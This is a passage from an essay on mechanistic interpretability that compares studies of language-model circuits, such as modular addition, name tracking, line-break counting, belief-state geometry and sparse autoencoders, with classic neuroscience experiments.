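A language model's objective can guide experiments as the toad's hunting guided Ewert's when a task has a single correct answer and the model sometimes gets it wrong. In these cases, the objective suggests varying how probable the answer is and how common the task is. Researchers can estimate both numerically from text, which they can't do for most properties of language. The resulting curves of accuracy against probability resemble Ewert's curves of turning against the length of a strip.

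Even there, the objective explains only the behavior. McCoy and colleagues' results show that GPT-4 relies on what is probable when its decoding is uncertain, but not which parts of the network do the decoding. Similarly, the fly's turning response didn't show which cells were responsible, and researchers found out by recording from the cells. An objective can also guide the search inside a network when the source of the data is simple and known, as with Othello.

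The training objective gives much less guidance for most of what people ask of a general-purpose model. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one system that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain why the first is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes the same point with data on how three models respond to rare failures. The responses differed between models and depended on how the researchers asked, and neither result could have been predicted from the next-token objective alone.

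Premise 5 is therefore wrong if it means that language models have no function in the historical sense. They have at least one, and its history is better documented than that of any animal function. But this function is too broad to suggest which variable a given part of the network tracks, so researchers need another guide, such as a narrow task they choose.

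## Language models studied on tasks the researchers chose

Researchers who choose a narrow task can recreate much of what experimenters had with owls and toads. They decide what varies in the input and what counts as a correct answer, and they need to explain only how the network does that task. Some train a small network on the task alone, while others write prompts that isolate one task in a model trained on ordinary text.

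### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network was a single-layer transformer (the architecture behind most language models). It received two numbers from 0 to 112 and scored each of the 113 possible answers. There are only 113 × 113, or 12,769, pairs of numbers, so the researchers could test the network on every possible stimulus.

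Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs. It soon answered those correctly but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method the trained network uses.

The network represents each number a as an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called a frequency. It stores the angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. To add two numbers, it rotates one number's point by the other's angle.

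The rule for doing this with cosines and sines follows from how a rotation moves the axes. Rotating by an angle β takes the point (1, 0) to (cos β, sin β) and the point (0, 1) to (−sin β, cos β). The point at angle α is cos α × (1, 0) + sin α × (0, 1), so the rotation takes it to:

cos α × (cos β, sin β) + sin α × (−sin β, cos β)

This point lies at angle α + β, so its coordinates are also cos(α + β) and sin(α + β). Matching the coordinates gives:

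cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The network computes both with α = wa and β = wb. It then scores each possible answer c by applying the cosine rule again, with −wc as the second angle:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest when a + b − c is 0 or 113, because 113 steps make a whole number of turns.

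Suppose the clock has only 5 hours and k is 1, so each step is 72°. To add 3 and 4, the network rotates 216° by 288°. The total is 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, or two steps. The scores are:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest score goes to 2, which is correct because 3 + 4 = 7 and 7 − 5 = 2.

With 113 numbers, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the correct one. At frequency k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer's total score is 5, and the total for an answer off by 8 is only about 1.4.

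Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. They replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas made of sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3%. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five.

The network met every condition in the argument because the researchers knew the variables, controlled them and trained the network for one job. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models use more and larger circuits to solve much harder tasks.

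Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime number also meet these conditions, but they were long hard to explain. Their activity seemed to involve every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the problem to the order in which earlier analysts had placed the numbers. Those analysts controlled every input, but they ordered the numbers by size, which put the wrong inputs next to each other. The numbers can instead be ordered by exponent. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 run 2, 4, 3, 1. Since 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³ modulo 5, multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 2⁵, or 32, which is 2 modulo 5, just as 12 is. When the researchers ordered the numbers this way, only a few frequencies remained, and multiplication turned out to be addition on a circle.

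Knowing the task does not tell researchers which circuit a network will learn, either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that networks trained on the same modular addition task learned different circuits when the training settings changed, much as owls and gerbils use different circuits to locate sounds.

### Finding the name that appears once

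Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model they had not trained, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They chose this task partly because a short method solves it: find the names, discard the one that repeats and give the other.

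The researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. For comparison, they made versions with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". These versions keep the grammar but repeat no name, so there is no single correct answer.

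The researchers looked for the circuit among the model's attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. They ran the model on an original sentence, but along one path through the network they replaced one head's output with that head's output on the three-name version. If the model's preference for the correct name fell sharply, that path carried information the task needed. They started with the heads that directly affect the answer and worked backward.

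They found 26 heads in seven groups, three of which do most of the work:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and signal where the first one was.
- S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads draw less on "John".
- Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

Removing all the name-mover heads lowered the model's preference for the correct name by only 5%, because backup heads, which the researchers included in the circuit, took over. Induction heads were already known for continuing patterns that appeared earlier in the text, but in this circuit their output marks the position of the repeated name. A researcher who had learned what these heads do from pattern continuation would therefore have misjudged their role in this task.

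Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average from the three-name sentences. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. But a simpler circuit without the backup heads did about as well, so this test could not show that the full circuit was complete.

They therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and compared the results. The two behaved similarly when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the two differed by as much as 87% of the original preference. The study also left out the blocks of neurons between the attention layers, although the model fails the task if researchers remove all of these blocks after the first.

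The researchers also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model finds the recipient by detecting which name repeats, then mentioning the recipient twice should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift. For comparison, they also wrote versions where the extra sentence was about John.

| Prompts | How often the model scored the wrong name higher |
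|---|---|
| Original | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the recipient | 23.4% |

The prediction was right, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

The researchers controlled which name repeats, but they could not plot a tuning curve without a scale for names. The task remains popular anyway. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the correct answer is a single token and the template varies in controlled ways.

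### Counting the characters in a line

Line breaking involves a variable that can be measured on a scale. Much of the text that models learn from, such as source code, old emails and court rulings, has lines of limited width. To predict the next token, a model must predict where each line will end. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published by Anthropic in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, does this.

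In one of their prompts, lines have at most 50 characters, and the unfinished last line has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which would add ten characters with its space and period, so the model predicts a line break. When the researchers changed the sentence so that the next word should be "tin", which fits, the model predicted it. The model has to infer both the line limit and the lengths of its tokens, because neither is in its input.

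The researchers controlled line width by removing the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserting new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. At every width, the model predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

Even with this control, the researchers first looked for the wrong quantities. They trained simple detectors, called probes, to read quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of token position and line width. They made progress by using features that a method related to sparse autoencoders had found without anyone specifying what to look for. These features showed that the model tracks the number of characters so far in the line separately from the line width. Dozens of features still seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could tell them apart only after measuring their responses to the text of controlled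 width.

### Tuning curves for a count

The researchers plotted each feature's tuning curve against the number of characters since the last line break. Ten features had smooth curves that together covered the range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. The curves widen as the count rises, as they do for neurons that respond to numbers. Gurnee and colleagues also compare the features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular location.

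As with the toad's responses to length and width, one parameter did not fully describe the responses. Three features were active over the same range of counts, but one responded at all line widths, another responded more strongly on long lines, and a third responded more strongly near the end of a line. Their curves would look much alike if plotted against the count alone.

Two or three neighboring features are active at most counts, so the model's activity moves along a continuous curve as the count rises. The researchers averaged the activity at each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions explained 95% of the variance in these averages. The curve therefore has an intrinsic dimensionality of one and a linear dimensionality of about six.

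The researchers explain why a curve represents the counts better than the alternatives. On a straight line, 150 counts would either sit too close together to tell apart or need an enormous range of values. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions uses far fewer and still keeps neighboring counts distinct.

This bending also affects tuning curves. When the researchers trained a separate probe for each count, each probe's response fell on both sides of its peak and then rose slightly again. They show mathematically that such ripples appear when many positions share a few dimensions. A simpler probe that assumed a straight line still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit, so accurate prediction did not reveal the shape of the representation.

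### From counting to breaking the line

Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the counting. Each head roughly estimates how many tokens have followed the previous line break. In effect, it multiplies that number by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads cover different distances from the line break, and adding their outputs gives a better estimate than any one head does.

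The model then has to compare the count with the line width. A simplified case, with both on a circle, shows how it can do this. Suppose a count of i lies at angle si and a line width of j lies at angle sj, where s is the angle per character. Multiplying their coordinates and adding the products gives cos(s(j − i)), by the same rule as in modular addition. That is largest when j = i, which is too late, because the line is already full. If the model first rotates the count forward by five characters, the result is:

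cos(s(j − i − 5))

This is largest when five characters remain. If the model represented the count and the width with a single number each, it could only multiply them, and the product would not peak near the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights perform such a rotation on the real curves. One head's output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, much as the fly's motion detector responds equally to two different speeds. The model uses several heads with different rotations, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes the whole range.

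Finally, the model combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the likely next word. It represents these two numbers along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. When the researchers tested one such boundary on real data, it ranked a random place where a line ended above a random place where one did not about 91% of the time.

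### Ablations and an illusion

When the researchers removed the six dimensions that hold the character count, the model's predictions got worse mainly where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum prompt, they replaced the activity for a count of 42 characters with the average activity for other counts, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly, even when they replaced only those six dimensions.

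They also found that, in other text, some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks the start of a block of changes in a format programmers use to compare versions of a file. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Of 180 two-character sequences they tried, most had a moderate effect and a few, mostly related to code, had a large one. Sequences that drew more of the counting heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

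This is stronger evidence than the ablations alone, because the researchers derived the illusion from what they had learned about particular heads. The result also shows that these heads have more than one use. The researchers left some questions open, including how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a later paper from T-Tech, repeats the experiment on openly available models and reports similar hill-shaped tuning curves. Labels written by another language model often missed the features' role in counting. How well a model breaks lines depends on more than its size.

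Some later work makes the curve's causal role less clear. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) removed an idealized version of the curve, a helix, from a model's activity. This had little effect on line breaking within the paper's main range of line widths, though errors grew as lines got longer. The helix may have missed part of the real curve, or the model may have had another way to track the length of shorter lines.

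### Predicting the internal geometry

Gurnee and colleagues explained their curve after finding it. If researchers write the process that generates the training data, they can sometimes calculate the geometry first. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few hidden states and produces a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure which state the process is in, but can assign a probability to each state. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities the belief state.

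After each token x, the ideal observer updates the probabilities:

new P(state s) = sum over old states r of [P(r) × P(r produces x and moves to s)] / P(x)

One of their examples produces 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. An observer who does not know where in the cycle the process is gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. Suppose the next token is 0. It was either the fixed 0, with probability 1/3, or a random 0, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. These add up to 1/2, so the observer divides each by 1/2 to get 2/3 and 1/3. If another 0 follows, the first must have been the random digit and the second the fixed 0, so the next token is certain to be 1.

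Two different belief states can give the same prediction for the next token. At the start, 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after the sequence 0, 1, because a random digit comes next. But in the second case, the observer knows that the token after the random digit will be 0. A network that predicts well throughout the sequence must distinguish these cases.

Shai and colleagues calculated every belief state for a process with three hidden states. The belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, when plotted in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. The researchers trained a small transformer on tokens from this process, then used linear regression to look for the triangle in its activity, which consists of 64 numbers. They found the predicted fractal. It collapsed when they shuffled the belief states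 among the inputs, which shows that regression could not have produced it from unrelated activity. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest.

In another process, many belief states shared the same next-token prediction. Distances between points in the network's activity matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore keeps distinctions that matter only for predicting later tokens.

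Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six openly available language models on data from 40 processes with known hidden states. Nobody had trained the models on such data. Each prompt contained 20,000 tokens from one process, written as the letters F, Q and V. Probes recovered the belief states from the models' activity, and the best R² for each process and model ranged from 0.83 to 0.99.

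A researcher can read information from a network that the network never uses, as Hu and colleagues warn, so Balcells and colleagues also replaced the part of the models' activity that held the belief state with the activity for a different one. The models' predictions shifted toward those that fit the new belief state, and inserting an unrelated belief state did not produce the same shift.

The researchers acknowledge that they chose processes that the models could predict well and whose belief states had a distinctive geometry. They also note that a belief state includes the next-token prediction, which alone could have produced the shift.

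Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, put a hidden variable into text closer to ordinary language. He had a language model write text while he strengthened one of eight unrelated features at each token. The strengthened feature usually stayed the same from one token to the next and occasionally changed to a neighbor on a ring of the eight. He generated 400,000 short documents this way and trained a small transformer on them from scratch.

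The best probe recovered the ideal observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active feature 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for the ideal observer, which had access to the model that wrote the text. Jerpelea then averaged the new model's activity for each of the eight states, using only the text before the first switch so that traces of a previous state could not create a ring by themselves. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible ways to arrange eight states in a ring. A model trained on text whose active feature jumped at random did not show the ring.

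The fit is much weaker than in the artificial sequences, and Jerpelea still chose the variable. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained model for such geometry without planting a variable. Only one candidate passed both the prediction test and the intervention test. The paper leaves open whether models represent abstract variables, such as the type of discourse, in this way.

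### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also simplify the network itself, which a biologist studying an owl can't do. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained language models whose weights were mostly zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They hoped this would untangle computations that are spread across an ordinary, dense network, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

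The researchers wrote simple tasks by hand, then removed parts of the model until only the smallest circuit that could still do each task remained. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well. Removing only the circuit's parts severely reduced performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for these tasks.

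Making the weights sparser lowers the model's capability, and the researchers had difficulty scaling the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated part of this work and found smaller circuits in the sparse models than in the dense model on two tasks, one on pronouns and one on the indirect object. On a third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits. According to its title, a circuit that is easy to read may also not be how the full model does the task.

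*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) dropped the hand-made tasks and tried to explain single weights, because one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, which was not true of dense models. If this holds up, researchers who can choose a network's structure may depend less on choosing its task.

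### What the choice of task leaves untested

These studies resemble the experiments on toads and flies. In both, researchers chose a response they could measure, varied a few properties of the input, compared internal activity with those properties, and then interfered with parts of the system. Like Ewert, the line-breaking researchers controlled the stimulus before they knew exactly which variables mattered.

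Gurnee and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that a model does consistently well, because these are likely to have clearer mechanisms. They also point out that perceptual tasks suit both neuroscience and interpretability because experimenters can easily alter the input. This supports the claim that a known, controllable variable helps.

But the same advice makes the claim hard to test. If researchers mostly choose tasks with convenient variables, their successes can't show how often they would succeed on tasks without them.

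The successes do show that premise 5 is too broad. A general-purpose model has no single low-dimensional variable, but researchers can find one for a particular task and vary it. They can then explain how the model does that task on the inputs they tried, but they have not established whether the circuit holds on other prompts or what the same parts do elsewhere, as the induction heads and the response to "@@" illustrate.

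Choosing a task also doesn't give researchers a scale for every part of it. In the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues could follow the count of 42 characters along a curve and through the heads that rotate it. For the steps that involve meaning, they relied on features alone. One feature raises the probability of "aluminum", but there is no axis for moving gradually from "aluminum" to "tin".

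## Language models studied across ordinary text

People rarely use templates when they write to language models. Explaining how a model completes 15 sentence patterns therefore explains very little of its behavior, unless the same parts of the model do the same thing on other text. The simplest check is to alter the prompts slightly and see whether the explanation still holds.

### The name circuit on altered prompts

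In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran this check on the circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had concluded that the circuit discards whichever name repeats, so it should fail when both names repeat.

The original prompts had the form "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". A second set added "Mary was happy" before the gift, so each name appeared twice. A third set also added "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" appeared three times and was the more natural name to discard.

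The researchers subtracted the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". If the difference is d, the model gives "Mary" e<sup>d</sup> times the probability of "John", so a difference of 3.48 makes "Mary" about 32 times as probable. They measured this difference for the whole model and for the circuit alone, replacing the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over many prompts.

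| Prompts | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit performed better on the new prompts than the model it was supposed to explain, so it failed to explain the model's behavior on them.

The ablation procedure caused this. Some of the circuit's heads detect repeated names. On the original prompts, only the connections from the second "John" to those heads mattered, so the circuit kept only those. On the new prompts, this also cut the connections from the extra mentions of "Mary", so the heads could detect only the repetition of "John". Because "John" was always the wrong answer, the circuit always suppressed the wrong answer. In the whole model, one of the heads that use this signal divided its attention about equally between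 the two repeated names.

Nainani and colleagues then traced a new circuit for each altered set. Both new circuits used the same 26 heads as the original. They differed from it only in having connections from the extra mentions of "Mary", which raised the number of connections from 110 to 120 for the second set and 130 for the third. On their own, these circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the model's score difference. The researchers only partly worked out how the model chooses between two repeated names. One head attends mainly to whichever name came first, and the model did better when that name was "Mary".

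The list of parts was therefore still correct after the change, but the description of what the parts do together was not. The change was also small, and the circuits that Rai and colleagues tested on more varied prompts carried over less well.

### Arithmetic as many partial rules

Arithmetic gives researchers nearly everything that the owl experimenters had. The experimenter can set the whole input, which is two numbers and an operation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four general-purpose models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, using only prompts that the models answered correctly, such as "226 − 68 =".

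Researchers studied how the smaller Llama 3 model does arithmetic by replacing the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and watching how the answer changed. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer, and about 200 neurons in each layer, or 1.5%, are enough to produce it.

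Because only two numbers vary, the researchers could draw each neuron's tuning curve as a map with one number on each axis. In these maps, they found no neuron that added or subtracted. One neuron became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether the first number was even.

Rules like these can combine to give an exact answer. In a hypothetical case, a second neuron boosts answers from 130 to 165 and a third boosts answers that end in 8. Only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, gets a boost from both of these invented rules and the real one.

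Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into rule types. When they removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems that fit the rule, and by less on other problems. In another of the models, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit a particular problem brought accuracy close to zero. When the smaller Llama 3 model got a problem wrong, it still had neurons with matching rules, but they added less to the correct answer's score.

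The small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 used one method, which can be written in two lines of trigonometry. Researchers also had a known, controllable variable when they studied the general-purpose models. It let them identify what individual neurons do, but it did not yield a short account of the whole mechanism. A known variable may make a mechanism easier to describe even if the mechanism is not simple.

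The researchers chose the rule types by looking at the maps, so they could have missed a pattern that is hard for people to see. These models also treat a number such as 226 as a single token, and a model that processes one digit at a time might use a method closer to the one taught in schools.

### One attention head across all its text

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, started with one attention head in GPT-2 small and studied what it does across all the text the model ordinarily processes. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found that this head lowers the score of the right answer, which is a strange thing for training to produce.

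The researchers used a public imitation of GPT-2's training text and looked for places where removing the head made the model's predictions worse. In their explanation, earlier layers predict "love" after "All's fair in love and", because words that have appeared once often appear again. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love", and lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". In the sentences about John and Mary, the right answer is always a name that has already appeared, so the head lowers the right answer's score. This made the head look like a defect on that narrow task, even though the same behavior helps the model on ordinary text.

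McDougall and colleagues tested the account on a sample from the 5% of cases where the head mattered most, and 80% of the sample fit. They also tested it directly from the weights, which let them cover the model's whole vocabulary without presenting any text. For 84.7% of tokens, the token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most when attending to it. For 95.7%, when the model was predicting the token, the head attended to that token more strongly than to any other.

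To measure how much of the head they had explained, they built a restricted version that could do only what the description allowed. It could attend only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and it could only lower those tokens' scores. They then calculated:

share explained = 1 − D(restricted head) / D(no head)

D is the average difference between the altered model's predictions and the original's. The result was 76.9% overall and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most.

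The figure covers the head's direct effect on the output, which is most of its effect. The account does not predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act. It also covers only one head in a small, early model, although the researchers found similar heads in a larger GPT-2 and weaker ones in another family of models.

Still, they described a component across ordinary text without a list of parameters for that text. The head's variable is whether the token the model is about to predict has already appeared. As with the toad's worm-like strips, the variable is a relation between two things. Researchers can calculate it exactly for any passage, unlike variables that involve meaning, which have no exact definition.

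### How a sparse autoencoder proposes variables

Many researchers have therefore looked for a method that proposes variables itself. The sparse autoencoder is the most popular. It takes a vector of the model's activity, x, and computes a strength for each feature in a large set:

z = σ(W<sub>enc</sub> x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

It then rebuilds the activity from those strengths:

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub> z + b<sub>dec</sub>

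The W's are tables of weights and the b's are constants. The function σ turns negative values into zero, so most features are inactive on any one input. Each column of W<sub>dec</sub> is one feature's direction in the model's activity. In the original version, training makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The squared difference penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second term penalizes features in proportion to their strength. The constant λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only the few strongest features on each input. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and name it, often with the help of another language model.

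The loss does not measure meaning, and its penalty on strength can favor the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a blue square is (1, 1). Separate features for blue and square rebuild this exactly with a strength of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature points along the diagonal. Because feature directions have length 1, it needs a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If there is room for it, the combined feature gives a lower loss, even though the model represents color and shape separately.

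*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in GPT-2 small. The researchers trained eight autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activations, so it had missed something. Others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what the smaller autoencoder already captured, and some of these resembled several of its features at once. Another autoencoder, trained on the feature directions themselves, split a feature for Einstein into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. The paper concludes that there is no single correct size and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

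### Whether two runs find the same features

Two laboratories that measure the angle of the same bar will get the same number. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether sparse autoencoders are similarly consistent. They trained autoencoders on the same activity in the same order and changed only the random numbers that set the starting weights. Two autoencoders for a small model shared 42% of their features, and two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so each run missed features that another run found.

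Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial activity whose true features were known. They built the activity from 3,200 invented features, with about 20 active at a time, and made some features more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%. The autoencoders mainly found the most common features.

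The same researchers then trained autoencoders on real models while holding parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. On a standard test of how well the features can be described in words, the partly random versions scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. On a test of changing one fact in a model without disturbing others, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. One of the partly random versions was less random than it may seem, because it let each direction move until its similarity to its random starting point fell to 0.8, which leaves a component of length 0.6 free to point anywhere. Still, the comparison shows that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

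Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average chance of reappearing was about 75%. That average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because they used larger autoencoders and a stricter definition of a match.

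The stable features mattered most for rebuilding the model's activity and preserving its predictions. Removing four times as many unstable features barely affected either. Unstable features also tended to track surface details. Automatic descriptions used the word "substring" for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the stable ones. Although the unstable features differed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of the model's activity. They may be like two maps that use different grid lines for the same territory, where a location on one can be converted to a location on the other. If so, the region is a real property of the model, but the individual features are partly a choice of how to describe it.

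In the most ambitious reply, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that every activity vector is a sum of a few features from one very long list. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, this list is the only efficient one. A shorter list that described the same activity exactly would need at least twice as many features for some inputs.

They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for the pair would save effort, but describing a tree on its own would then take that word plus a second word for "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once the scenes vary.

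The theory predicts that an autoencoder too small to learn every feature will find the most common ones, and that larger autoencoders will keep these and add more. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this with autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the autoencoder with roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger ones. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, whereas the features found by principal component analysis overlapped by at most 15% and usually not at all. As others had reported, some broad features disappeared at middle sizes, but they returned at the largest.

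These results come from two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, rather than from models that write text. They show that autoencoders agree with one another, which is necessary if the features are real but doesn't show that a model uses them. The theory also requires a suitable level of sparsity, which researchers don't know in advance. Even so, the findings fit with those of the theory's critics, since common features recur across runs and sizes and rare ones often don't. The features an autoencoder recovers therefore depend on what is common in the text researchers give it.

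### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly when researchers already know what they are looking for. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence. One evaluation used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A simple classifier trained on an autoencoder's features did no better than one trained directly on the activity of Gemma 2, a Google model. In another evaluation, which used 500 concepts, four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an autoencoder did. Asking a model to write about a chosen subject also worked better than strengthening a feature. In response to such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

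The position paper argues that these tasks all start with a named concept, and that autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts nobody has named. In one of its examples, researchers looked for properties of news headlines that predict how many people engage with them. Hypotheses drawn from an autoencoder's features were statistically significant more often than those from other methods, including asking a language model, and raters found them more helpful.

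The other main example comes from Anthropic, whose researchers used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder in 2025 to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active. The researchers altered this activity and confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme. When the model added 36 and 59, the active features included one for answers that end in 5 and one for adding a number near 40 to a number near 50. These are partial rules of the kind that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models.

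Activity rebuilt by an autoencoder can't contain more information than the original, so a classifier that knows its target gains nothing from using the rebuilt version. A list of candidates is useful to a researcher without a target, and errors in it do less harm because the researcher can check each candidate without the autoencoder. For example, the researcher can use click counts to check whether headlines that ask a question get more clicks.

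Autoencoders can therefore suggest variables worth testing, much as digital twins can for visual cortex. But the successes are few, and the people who collected them were arguing for the method. Failing to find a feature for a behavior also doesn't show that the model lacks the behavior, because the autoencoder run may have missed it.

### From one model to another

Even a well-tested finding usually comes from one model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that nobody has defined the population that GPT-2 small is supposed to represent. It is also unclear what it means for two models to have "the same" circuit, since the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott proposes five ways in which parts of two models could correspond:

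- They do the same thing.
- They appear at a similar point in training.
- They sit at a similar depth in the network.
- They have similar relations to other parts.
- They occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights.

A finding might carry over in some of these ways and not in others, as with sound localization in the owl and the gerbil.

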